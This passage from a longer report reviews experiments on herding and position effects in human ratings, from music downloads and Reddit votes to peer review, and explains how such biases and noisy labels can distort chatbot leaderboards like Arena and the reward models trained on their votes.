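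## How strongly do visible votes sway people in practice?

In a cascade experiment, everyone judges the same item in turn. People who vote on a website choose what to look at, and the site often lists popular items first. A visible vote there can therefore draw attention to an item or move it up the page, as well as change what people think of it. Only the effect on judgment applies directly to raters who must judge whatever item comes next.

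The effect of seeing votes is hard to separate from the effect of position on the page. Suppose two answers are equally good and a website sorts them by votes. One gets the first vote by luck and moves to the top, where more people read it. It will probably pull further ahead even if nobody looks at the vote counts.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could play songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. A randomly chosen fifth saw only the band and song names. The rest joined one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, so the researchers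 could compare how the same songs' popularity developed in each one.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a separate random order, so popular songs had no advantage in position. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds where people saw download counts than in the group that saw none. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects grew in the second run, which listed songs by popularity. But the researchers had also replaced a grid with a single column, so position, layout and download counts may all have contributed to the increase.

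The most popular songs among people who saw no counts rarely did badly in the eight worlds where counts were visible, and the least popular rarely did well. Songs in between could rank almost anywhere.

The counts may have affected what people played more than what they liked. In the first run, people who saw counts downloaded 30% of the songs they played, compared with 29% for those who didn't. In the second run, the figures were 40% and 39%. These small differences give little reason to think the counts made people much keener on the songs overall, though the totals could hide changes that cancel out, such as more downloads per play for popular songs and fewer for unpopular ones.

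In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of a single vote on a news site where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments an up-vote or a down-vote and left the rest alone. The next person to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up. If 5 in 100 people would normally have done so, 6.6 in 100 would do so after the extra vote. The final scores of these comments were 25% higher on average.

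Down-votes had no clear overall effect. They attracted more negative votes, but also more positive ones from people who apparently wanted to correct them. This result is also less precise, because there were only 1,942 down-votes, compared with 4,049 up-votes, according to the Wikipedia article *Social influence bias*.

A comment's score could rise because people changed their opinions or because more of those who already liked it voted. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the study, explains that the researchers could follow the same users over time. They found little sign that the extra votes brought out a different kind of voter, but the share of up-votes changed within groups of similar users. Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect. That part is relevant to paid raters, who must judge every item.

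The effect also depended on the topic. MIT News reported that up-votes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern, so using it to predict which prompts are most vulnerable to herding would be risky.

Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a similar experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts. A program randomly gave each post an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, and recorded its score four days later. After the researchers subtracted their own vote, posts given an up-vote scored 11% higher on average and those given a down-vote scored 5% lower.

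These averages depend heavily on a few very successful posts. Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and an up-vote didn't change the median. But an up-vote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. An early vote therefore seems to matter most for posts already capable of becoming popular.

Down-votes did lasting harm on Reddit but not on the news site, perhaps because the two sites order content differently. Reddit ranks posts by score, so a down-voted post also loses visibility. On the news site, votes did not affect the order of comments, so readers had more chance to correct a down-vote. The news site also let users mark others as friends, and friends may have defended one another's comments.

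*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) adds an experiment on Reddit comments. A down-vote lowered the average final score by 37%, while an up-vote had no clear effect on the average. Each comment was equally likely to get an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, but the three groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce such uneven groups. If comments dropped out of the data at different rates, perhaps because users deleted them, the 37% may partly reflect which comments remained.

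### The same beers on two sites

A product's first rating usually partly reflects its quality, so a link between first and later ratings doesn't prove herding. Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, tried to get around this problem by following the same beers on two rating sites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer. They found 254 beers with at least five ratings on both sites whose first rating was in the top 15% on one site and the bottom 15% on the other. Users of both sites could see a beer's average so far and its latest ratings.

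When a beer's first rating was high on one site and low on another, its second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site with the high first rating. Among beers with at least 20 ratings on each site, the long-run average was still 0.28 standard deviations higher there.

The long-run average includes the first rating, which explains some of that gap. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average first ratings in the top and bottom 15% are about 3 standard deviations apart. For a beer with exactly 20 ratings, the first rating would contribute about 0.15 standard deviations to the gap. Most of these beers probably had more ratings, so the contribution would be smaller.

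The larger concern is that the two sites' users may have had different tastes. Lederrey and West checked that neither site's users were much more likely to give the high first rating to beers of the most common styles or from the main countries. This check is weak for the most extreme pairs, because few of them share a style.

The pattern over time also suggests that half a standard deviation may overstate the effect of herding, though some herding probably occurred. Suppose everyone moves far enough towards the displayed average to create a gap of that size in the second rating. The gap should then fall below 0.2 standard deviations by the fifth rating, because the first rating counts for less as more arrive. Lederrey and West found that the gap stayed roughly constant. People may respond to individual reviews as well as the average, or some of the gap may come from lasting differences in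 taste.

### Separating votes from position

Hogg and Lerman (2015), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, asked online workers to recommend interesting stories from a list of 100 science articles. Some workers saw no vote counts and got the stories in random order. From their votes, the researchers estimated each story's appeal and how likely people were to look at each position:

chance of a vote = appeal of the story × chance of looking at its position

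Hogg and Lerman used a story's appeal and position to predict how many workers would vote for it, then compared these predictions with the votes of workers who could see earlier vote counts. For example, if 10% of people who look at a story recommend it, and 20% of workers look at its position, 2% of all workers should vote for it. Since the predictions already account for appeal and position, any difference should reflect the visible counts.

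One study divided the range of visible vote counts into four equal parts. After adjustment for appeal and position, stories in the highest part got about twice as many votes as those in the lowest. The corresponding ratios were 3 for appeal and 4 for position, so visible votes had a smaller effect than either. The twofold estimate is imprecise because only 165 of some 81,000 story displays had counts in the highest part.

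The counts also seem to have changed people's judgments. Workers who clicked through to a full article recommended it 50% of the time when they saw no counts and 66% when they did. The researchers found this increase when they compared the same stories with and without counts, so it was not just because people clicked on better stories. But people who saw counts clicked less often, and those who still clicked on a given story may have been more interested in it to begin with.

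Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, used a task closer to judging chatbot answers. Online workers chose the best answer to questions about English from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Some saw the answers in random order without scores. Others saw them ranked by score, highest first. The scores were presented as counts of earlier votes, but the researchers had generated them at random.

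In a study by Burghardt and colleagues, workers choosing between two answers without scores picked the first less than half the time. With scores, they picked it 58% of the time. But once the researchers controlled for position, the size of the score made no significant difference, and they describe the separate effect of perceived popularity as negligible.

The answer on top always had the higher score, so controlling for position also removes the effect of knowing which answer was more popular. The test therefore shows only that a large lead in score did not clearly sway workers more than a small one. Seeing scores still made workers more likely to choose the first answer, perhaps because they trusted the ranking. They also moved their mouse over the later answers less often when scores were visible, which suggests they gave those answers less attention.

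A change in how Stack Exchange sites ordered answers helps isolate the effect of position. Until August 2009, the sites listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that in random order. Burghardt and colleagues examined about 3 million votes on the largest site, Stack Overflow, each cast for one of two answers with the same score, so visible popularity could not explain a preference for the answer listed first.

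The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, its chance was about 45% when it always came first and 35% when the order was random. The 35% is an average of the cases where it came first and those where it came second. If its chance was still 45% when it came first, it must have been about 25% when it came second, so moving up one place nearly doubled its chance.

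This comparison assumes that nothing else important changed when the rule did. Burghardt and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they looked only at the six months before and after the change. An earlier study that combined all the data found no significant effect, probably because position matters much less when there are only a few answers.

*Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020) isolates the effect of a popularity label. Nearly 1,200 online workers each answered ten questions, such as how many dots a picture contained, by choosing between two suggested answers. The researchers put the answers in random order. Half the workers saw a false label calling the first answer the most popular, and the other half saw no label.

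Workers chose the first answer 52% of the time without the label and 59% with it. The answer was in the same position in both cases, so the label accounts for the difference of 7 percentage points. For two equally good answers, this would add about 0.28 to the order term in the Bradley–Terry model, or 49 points on the rating scale that leaderboards use. The experiment can't show how well the label would have worked on the second answer, where any preference for the first would have reduced its effect.

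### Do more votes correct the error?

Whether errors from visible ratings fade depends partly on who follows them. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, studied this with a mathematical model and simulations. Each person has a private rating r, sees the average so far, x, and gives a rating between the two:

rating given = λx + (1 − λ)r

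The weight λ measures how much the person follows the average. If λ is unrelated to whether people like the item, the average eventually settles at the true mean of the private ratings, even if a few early ratings are unlucky or dishonest.

If people who dislike the item are more easily swayed than those who like it, or the reverse, the average settles in the wrong place:

long-run average = true mean − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − average λ)

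The covariance Cov(λ, r) is positive when people with higher private ratings follow the average more. Suppose instead that half of the raters would give an answer 8 and ignore the average, while the other half would give it 4 but move halfway towards the average. The true mean is 6, but the displayed average settles at about 6.7, however many people rate the answer and whatever the first rating was.

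Early ratings can have a permanent effect when opinions are polarized and people defer more to an average far from their own view. Suppose half the raters would give a 2 and half an 8, and they all ignore an average within 3 points of their own rating but move 90% of the way towards one further away. The average then settles near 2.5 or 7.5, depending on the early ratings. If people defer less to an average far from their own view, the long-run average is the same whatever the early ratings were. Kontalexi and colleagues did not test which kind of behavior is more common.

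Sorting by votes can also make an early mistake permanent. Burghardt and colleagues proposed a model to explain their experiment with labels, in which some people choose the first answer whatever its quality, some choose at random and the rest choose on merit. If nobody chose at random, the 59% figure would mean that 18% automatically took the first answer. A worse answer that reached the top by luck would then stay there unless more than about 61% of the people choosing on merit preferred the better one. This may also explain why the best and worst songs in the music experiment did roughly as well as expected, while those in between were so unpredictable.

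### When visible votes do little harm or help

More unequal votes don't necessarily mean a worse ranking. If visible votes help people find good items sooner, those items can build up a large, deserved lead.

In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, showing vote counts made the results more unequal but did not significantly weaken the link between a story's votes and its appeal. When the most recently recommended story moved to the top, the correlation was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. When everyone saw the same fixed order, the correlation was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them. With only 100 stories, that drop could be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real weakening of the link.

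Workers who saw counts finished about 20% sooner. Among those who opened any articles, the average number opened fell from 4.3 to 2.5. This is a benefit if the goal is to find good articles with little effort, but less welcome if a developer is paying people to read the material and form their own opinions.

Popularity among people who saw no votes is also an imperfect measure of quality. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, instead measured how much people learned. Online workers wrote short explanations for two courses, one in art and one in programming. Others then voted for the most useful explanations. Three groups of 25 voters saw the running totals, with the leading explanations first. A fourth group of 25 saw the explanations in random order, without totals. About 100 new learners per group in each course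 then studied the two winning explanations for each lesson.

Learners reported improving more when the explanations came from the groups with visible votes than when they came from the fourth group. Their average test scores were also higher, but not significantly. Outside professors saw no clear difference in quality between the two sets.

The evidence for a benefit is weaker than you would expect from the number of learners, because everyone in a group studied the same winning explanations. Each course had only one set of winners from hidden votes, and that set could have been poor by chance. The explanations also appeared in a different order when votes were visible, so the effect of the votes can't be separated from the effect of the order. Still, the experiment shows that visible votes don't always lead people to poor content.

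### A trial with expert reviewers

Raters sometimes discuss a difficult item after giving their own verdicts. The closest large experiment to this situation took place at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the first person to speak had undue influence. They asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion for 755 papers, and the most negative reviewer to start it for another 789.

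The requests substantially affected who spoke first. On a scale from 1 to 6, initial scores from the reviewers who spoke first averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. But the conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, the opposite of what herding would predict. The difference was not significant (p = 0.122), and the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 percentage points lower in the first group to 1 point higher. Since many reviewers ignored the request, the effect of actually speaking first could be somewhat larger than this interval implies, but strong herding towards the first speaker is unlikely.

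Reviewers did influence one another. The spread of their scores shrank by about a fifth in both groups, and those who spoke first tended to move towards the average. But they had all written reviews before the discussion and could read one another's, so the first speaker revealed little that was new. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about raters who see a colleague's verdict before forming their own.

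Greater agreement after a discussion does not show that the verdicts have improved. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between pairs. If discussion had helped everyone find the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too.

### How close are these settings to rating model outputs?

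| Study | What people saw | What varied | Effect | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues, first run | Download counts, songs in random order | Whether people saw counts, and which world they joined (random) | More unequal and less predictable downloads | Yes, with little change as more people took part |
| Muchnik and colleagues | Scores on comments | One early vote (random) | Up-vote raised final scores 25%; down-vote had no clear effect | Yes, for up-votes |
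| Glenski and colleagues | Scores on posts, which also affected rank | One vote within the first hour (random) | Up-vote +11%, down-vote −5% | Yes, after four days |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | Scores on comments, which also affected rank | One vote within the first hour (random) | Down-vote −37%, but the groups were suspiciously uneven | Yes, after four days |
| Lederrey and West | Average and recent ratings of beers | First rating (roughly random) | Second rating 0.5 standard deviations higher | 0.28 among beers with 20 or more ratings |
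| Hogg and Lerman | Vote counts on 100 stories | Whether people saw counts; story order for those who didn't (random) | Twofold difference between highest and lowest counts | Similar for early and later users |
| Burghardt and colleagues (2018), experiment | Scores, highest first | Scores and order (random) | First of two answers chosen 58% of the time, against under 50% without scores | Not tested |
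| Burghardt and colleagues (2018), Stack Overflow | Two answers with equal scores | Order rule (changed in August 2009) | Older answer up to 30% likelier to get the vote when always first | Not tested |
| Burghardt and colleagues (2020) | First of two answers, with or without a "most popular" label | Label and order (random) | First answer chosen 59% of the time, against 52% | Simulated only |
| Celis and colleagues | Vote totals, highest first | Whether voters saw totals (random) | More self-reported learning; test scores not significantly higher | Not tested |
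| Stelmakh and colleagues | Other reviews and a discussion | Who received the request to speak first (random) | No significant effect on acceptance | No effect on the final decision |

The 2020 experiment by Burghardt and colleagues most closely resembles the format of a pairwise comparison of model outputs. Paid workers saw two answers, had to pick one and could not choose what to look at next. But the questions were hard to answer by eye, which gave workers good reason to rely on the popularity label. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has more evidence to judge by when one contains an obvious mistake, and perhaps less when both are good. A specific vote from a trusted colleague might also influence a rater more than a vague claim of popularity.

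The beer ratings are a better guide than the Reddit and music website results for projects where raters score one output at a time and can see the average so far. This is because much of the effect on Reddit and the music website could come from people choosing what to open.

None of these experiments showed people other raters' votes on answers from a modern language model. Thakur and colleagues' study of cited sources is closer because its assessors judged AI-written answers. They agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its label. But they saw one verdict from an AI, and people may treat a colleague's vote differently. A direct test would give raters the same pairs of chatbot answers and randomly show a colleague's vote for the first answer, a vote for the second, or no vote.

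## How far do these effects distort leaderboards and reward models?

Voters on Arena don't see each other's votes, so much of what swayed people in the website experiments is absent. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad".

Arena fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to all the votes at once. *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by LMSYS, the group that started the leaderboard, gives the formula. For each vote, the regression codes the left model as +1 and the right model as −1, then predicts whether the left model wins. It has no term for the effect of appearing on the left or the right.

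Because Arena assigns sides at random, a habit of clicking left doesn't favor one model over another. Hiding the models' names keeps voters from rewarding a famous company, except when they recognize a model. Arena also discards votes from conversations in which users tried to make the models identify themselves, which made up less than 4% of votes in July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

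Arena's rules for video used to be looser. In 2025, people on the chat service Discord could vote on videos made from someone else's prompt. The models' names appeared after two votes, and Arena counted only the votes cast before that. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote, so nobody can follow an earlier voter on the same pair.

### What carries over from one vote to the next

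Randomizing the side on which each model appears doesn't remove the effects of earlier votes. After voting, a user can ask a follow-up question, which two newly chosen models answer. Both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. After a tie, each receives the earlier answer from its own side. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that about 70% of votes were the first in a conversation. Including later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

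The distortion may depend partly on which model wrote the previous winning answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less between the first vote and the second when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. Gemini models may continue better from text that resembles their own. Voters who have just picked a Gemini answer may also like Gemini's style, and so be more likely to pick it again. The same comparison for OpenAI's models gave mixed results.

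In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and votes from these comparisons have counted towards the rankings since May. Arena found that the votes favored the model on the left, as well as models from the same organization as the earlier answers. It added a term for each bias to the regression for four of its leaderboards, but didn't report the size of the biases in its changelog.

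A bias toward the left-hand answer is plausible here, because someone who wants to continue a chat has a reason to take the first acceptable answer, like the programmers in Copilot Arena. These comparisons also produce no ties, because Arena drops the votes of users who skip.

Any bias in Arena's ordinary comparisons is probably small. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an early sample of Arena votes in which 31.6% went to answer A, 32.5% to answer B and the rest to ties. On the FlagEval-Arena site, which mainly serves Chinese users, the shares were 41.0% and 44.1%. If both sites assigned positions at random, these figures imply order terms of about −0.03 for Arena and −0.07 for FlagEval-Arena, or 5 and 12 rating points in favor of B. Chance could easily explain the difference on Arena, but it is a less likely explanation for FlagEval-Arena, which had collected tens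 of thousands of votes.

### What a position effect does to a score

Suppose model A is 0.2 stronger than model B, which is about 35 points on the leaderboard's scale, and the order term favors the left by 0.4. A wins 64.6% of decided votes on the left and 45.0% on the right. If A appears equally often on each side, it wins 54.8% overall, compared with 55.0% if position had no effect. A Bradley–Terry model without an order term would estimate the gap at about 33 points.

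With balanced sides, the position effect shrinks the gap by only about 4%. It shrinks other gaps by a similar proportion, so the ranking should stay the same.

If A gets the left side 60% of the time, its win rate is 0.6 × 64.6% + 0.4 × 45.0%, or 56.7%, and the fitted gap is about 47 points. If A gets it only 40% of the time, the gap is about 20 points.

In LMArena's sample ranking from July 2025, an extra 14 points would lift the ninth-placed model to fourth. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. In the sample ranking, the ninth model's rank spread would already reach up to fourth place. More votes would narrow the range but would not remove a 14-point bias.

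Random assignment is very unlikely to produce a 60–40 split over many votes. In 1,000 votes, a model would rarely appear on the left more than 53% of the time. An imbalance of that size would be worth about 4 points, and the confidence intervals already allow for such chance variation. A lasting imbalance needs a cause connected with the model itself.

Response speed is one possible cause. Zheng and colleagues, discussing slow reasoning models, point out that if a site displays answers while the models are still writing, people can start with whichever is ready first. People would then tend to read a faster model's answer first, whichever side it was on, so shuffling the sides would not balance out the effect.

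### The cost of inattentive voters

Some voters may always take the top answer without comparing the two. Suppose 70% do this, which is close to the share that could explain Copilot Arena's results, and the other 30% compare fairly. With random positions, the inattentive votes split evenly between the models. If attentive voters prefer model A 60% of the time, A's overall win rate is:

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53%

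A is now 3 percentage points above an even split instead of 10. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting the smaller lead takes about 11 times as many votes ((10/3)²). The lead would exceed the 95% margin of error after about 1,070 votes instead of 96.

The table compares this with position effects that influence every voter equally, assuming balanced positions and an analysis without an order term. The last column gives the share of randomly reversed votes that would do the same damage.

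| Voters | A 60% win rate appears as | A 70-point gap appears as | Votes needed | Equivalent share of reversed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 60% | 70 points | 1× | 0% |
| Order term of 0.4 | 59.6% | 68 points | 1.1× | 2% |
| Order term of 1.8 | 55% | 35 points | 4× | 25% |
| 70% always take the top answer | 53% | 21 points | 11× | 35% |

Either an order term of 1.8 or a 70% share of inattentive voters would give the top answer about 85% of the votes. But the inattentive voters do much more damage, because their votes contain no information about quality. We therefore can't work out how much information a site has lost just from how often the top answer wins.

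Inattention can also distort the ranking if it affects some models more than others. Suppose two equally good models each win 60% of attentive votes against the same opponent. If 10% of voters were inattentive when judging the first model and 70% were when judging the second, the models' win rates would be 59% and 53%, and their leaderboard scores would differ by about 42 points.

Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. This should catch someone who clicks left dozens of times in a row, but the same habit is much harder to detect in people who vote only a few times, because someone who judges three pairs fairly has about a one-in-four chance of picking the same side each time.

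### When one of the models is already in use

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons users make during ordinary chats. Registered users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison, which they can decline before seeing either answer. One answer comes from the model they are using and the other from another model. The application hides both models' names until the user chooses an answer.

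The winning answer stays in the conversation, and the application encourages the user to switch to the model that wrote it. After a tie, the current model's answer stays.

The model in use may have an advantage that has little to do with its latest answer. It probably wrote the earlier replies in the conversation, and the user may have chosen it because they like its style. A win also makes a model more likely to be in use at the next comparison, so a lucky win could raise its chance of winning again.

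Scale adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model to account for this. A fixed intercept, δ, measures the advantage of one side, just like the order term. An "in-flow indicator" measures the advantage of being the model in use, which can be written as λ. Together they give:

P(left beats right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_left − u_right + δ + λx))

Here x is 1 if the model in use is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. To estimate δ and λ separately, Scale needs that model to appear on both sides. If it were always on the left, x would always be 1, and Scale could estimate only the sum of δ and λ.

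Suppose two models are equally good, but one of them is the model in use in 80% of their comparisons. If λ is 0.2, that model wins 53% of the votes, and a regression that leaves out λ would rate it about 21 points higher than the other. When Showdown launched, the models ranked third to seventh were within 16 points of one another. They included GPT-4.1, by far the most popular model in the application.

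The correction may also remove some real differences in quality. People may stay with a model because it is better at the kind of question they ask, and λ includes this in the advantage of being in use. λ also does not make the votes within a conversation independent, although about 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons.

Scale also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after accounting for length and formatting, and suggests that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought. Reading order could also explain the preference. Both answers appear on screen as the models write them, so users may have read the faster one first and remembered the slower one better. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh place, so it matters which explanation is right.

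### How few votes can change the top rank

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes that most influenced which model ranked first. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removes the votes that most help the leader, and then recalculates the scores.

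In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Swapping the top two models required removing 18 of 10,501 votes on the web design leaderboard and 92 of 3,355 on MT-bench, in which experts judge answers to 80 prepared questions.

Huang and colleagues think the experts and the carefully chosen questions probably make MT-bench more stable. But MT-bench covers only six models, so its top two may be further apart.

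This is a worst case, because no ordinary bias would single out the two most influential votes. The result shows that the leading models were almost tied, but not that order effects decided which came first. Sports rankings can be fragile too. Removing 17 games from a dataset of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top team.

A small bias matters more when the models' ratings are close. With an order term of 0.4, a model gains about 1.4 rating points for each additional percentage point of its votes in which it has the favored side. The fourth and fifth models in LMArena's sample ranking are 1.3 points apart, so they would swap places if the fifth had the favored side 51% of the time. The top model leads by 26 points, so the second would need the favored side nearly 70% of the time to catch up.

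Careless voting can also change models' rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

A leaderboard can also rank models correctly but misstate the odds that one beats another. Bakshi and colleagues adjusted Arena's scores for the fact that votes between related models are more decisive than expected. The order barely changed, but the original scores had put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. For example, under the original scores, one version of the model Yi-Large had a 55% chance of beating another, but it won 65% of their 229 decided votes. A company deciding whether to replace an old version of a model with a new one may care more about these odds than about the ranks.

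### What a reward model learns from the votes

A reward model's training data usually contains the text of both answers but not their positions, so the model can't learn that raters favor the answer on the left. If each answer is equally likely to appear on either side, a position effect adds noise to the labels. The model then learns smaller differences between answers and needs more data, but the noise doesn't bias it toward the wrong kind of answer.

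The position effect becomes a shared bias when position is correlated with a feature of the text. Suppose a developer compares its old model with a new one that uses more bullet points, and the new model's answers appear on the favored side 60% of the time. With an order term of 0.4, the new model would win 52% of votes even if the answers were equally good. A reward model could fit this result by adding about 0.08 to the score of answers with bullet points.

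Training a chatbot against the reward model could then amplify this error, because the chatbot would get the extra 0.08 every time it used bullet points. Long answers could gain an unfair advantage in the same way if they finished loading last and raters favored the answer they read last.

### What happened when labels were flipped on purpose

Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models, using 160,800 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. He switched the preferred and rejected answers in a randomly chosen 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of pairs. He then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters and tested them on 8,552 unchanged pairs.

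Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which preferred answers outscored rejected ones. He estimated that flipping 16% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, was much less sensitive. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, which a developer could easily miss.

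With 10% of the labels flipped, the reward model scored a different answer higher in about 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy dropped only slightly because most of these changes canceled out, with roughly 6% of pairs going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of the changes may have come from randomness in training rather than the flipped labels.

The test labels are also unreliable, which makes a loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. In Wu's experiment on swapped choices, people judging pairs from the same dataset agreed with its labels only 56% of the time.

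Random label flips can halve the margin between two answers, but the better answer still tends to score higher. Flipping a share ε of labels at random changes a win rate of p to p + ε(1 − 2p). For close pairs, this multiplies the difference in scores by about 1 − 2ε, which is one half when ε is 25%. Wu's two estimates fall on either side of that figure.

Wu also used the smaller reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels had been flipped at random, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. This was inevitable, because such labels carry no information about which answer people preferred. The smaller models' own scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of options grew, because the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of 8 even if the scores are meaningless.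 A developer who looked only at these scores would not notice the problem.

Wu set the number of flipped labels and chose them without regard to position, so the experiment doesn't measure order effects. The earlier table allows a rough comparison. With balanced positions, an order term of 0.4 does about as much damage as flipping 2% of labels, well below the lowest level Wu tested. An order term of 1.8 is equivalent to flipping about 25%, and having 70% inattentive raters is equivalent to flipping 35%. A position effect would therefore have to be about as strong as Copilot Arena's to do the damage Wu found at higher flip rates.

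In another test, Wu flipped the labels of only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the reward signal. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Position effects also change more votes when answers are close, but they should do less damage than Wu's flips. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, which taught the reward model to prefer the wrong answers. When positions are random, a position effect helps the better answer about as often as it hurts it, so even a very strong effect would only make the labels for close pairs random.

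### Do published rankings influence later votes?

There seems to be no direct test of whether Arena's published rankings influence later votes. Since the site hides the models' names, voters can't simply look up which of the two ranks higher.

The closest evidence comes from how Arena handles newly released models. Companies can test models anonymously before release. Once a model is public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive and warns that the score may shift as people's prompts and votes change. Publicity could cause such a shift, but so could new users asking different questions. Arena does not appear to have published a comparison of votes before and after release that would help separate these explanations.

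Rankings have affected which models voters see. In 2025, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that the site showed the best models more often to improve the user experience. This gave the leading models more votes, which made their scores more precise but not higher. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models now usually have an equal chance of being shown, and the regression reweights votes to correct for any differences.

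Rankings could influence scores less directly, through the comparisons in ordinary chats. Users there know which model they are talking to, and may have chosen it because it ranks highly. If other models from the same company have an advantage in the comparison, one model's high rank could help raise the others' scores. The term that Arena added in May 2026 should remove the average advantage, but outsiders can't tell how much that advantage mattered without knowing its size. To test the effect of rankings more directly, Arena could hide the leaderboard from a random group of visitors and compare their votes with everyone else's.

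## How can the effects be detected and corrected in data already collected?

An analyst who has only the prompts, answers and winners can't test for most of these effects. The tests need a record of how each judgment came about, which developers have to save during collection because they usually can't reconstruct it later.

| What to record | What an analyst can test with it |
|---|---|
| Which answer was on which side, or came first | Whether one side wins too often |
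| An anonymous ID for each rater | Whether a few people account for an effect |
| The judgment's place in the session | Whether verdicts change as the session goes on |
| The previous item and its score | Assimilation, contrast and the gambler's fallacy |
| When the item appeared and when the rater answered | Whether the rater had time to read both answers, and when they took breaks |
| Which other verdicts were visible | Anchoring and herding |

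Public datasets contain some of the information needed to detect these effects. In the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released, the main fields include the winner, a session ID and the vote's number within the session. A session is one continuous conversation, so these fields link votes within a conversation but not across one person's conversations.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using timestamps to work out how long a rater had been working and when they paused. This requires rater IDs. Without them, an analyst can still look for sudden changes in verdicts across the whole project, for example after a change to the guidelines.

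Timestamps also reveal votes that came too quickly. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared language models at a conference and online, counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. It also dropped all votes from browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed. A filter like this will discard some sensible quick votes against an obviously broken answer, and it can't catch people who wait without reading.

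### Does one side win too often?

The simplest check is each side's share of the decided votes. If the sides were random, each should win about half.

*SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social skills, applied this check to human votes. Option B got 43.63% of the votes, option A got 39.23%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, B won 52.7% of the votes, which corresponds to an order term of about 0.11 in its favor if each model was equally likely to be A or B. The paper calls this a mild effect.

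An even split of votes between A and B does not always rule out a position effect. If the people preparing a dataset reassign the labels, the split can come out even however people voted. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined 137,293 decided votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. Model A won 49.94% of them, but according to the paper, the release was balanced by construction. To test for a position effect, an analyst needs to know where each answer appeared on the original screen.

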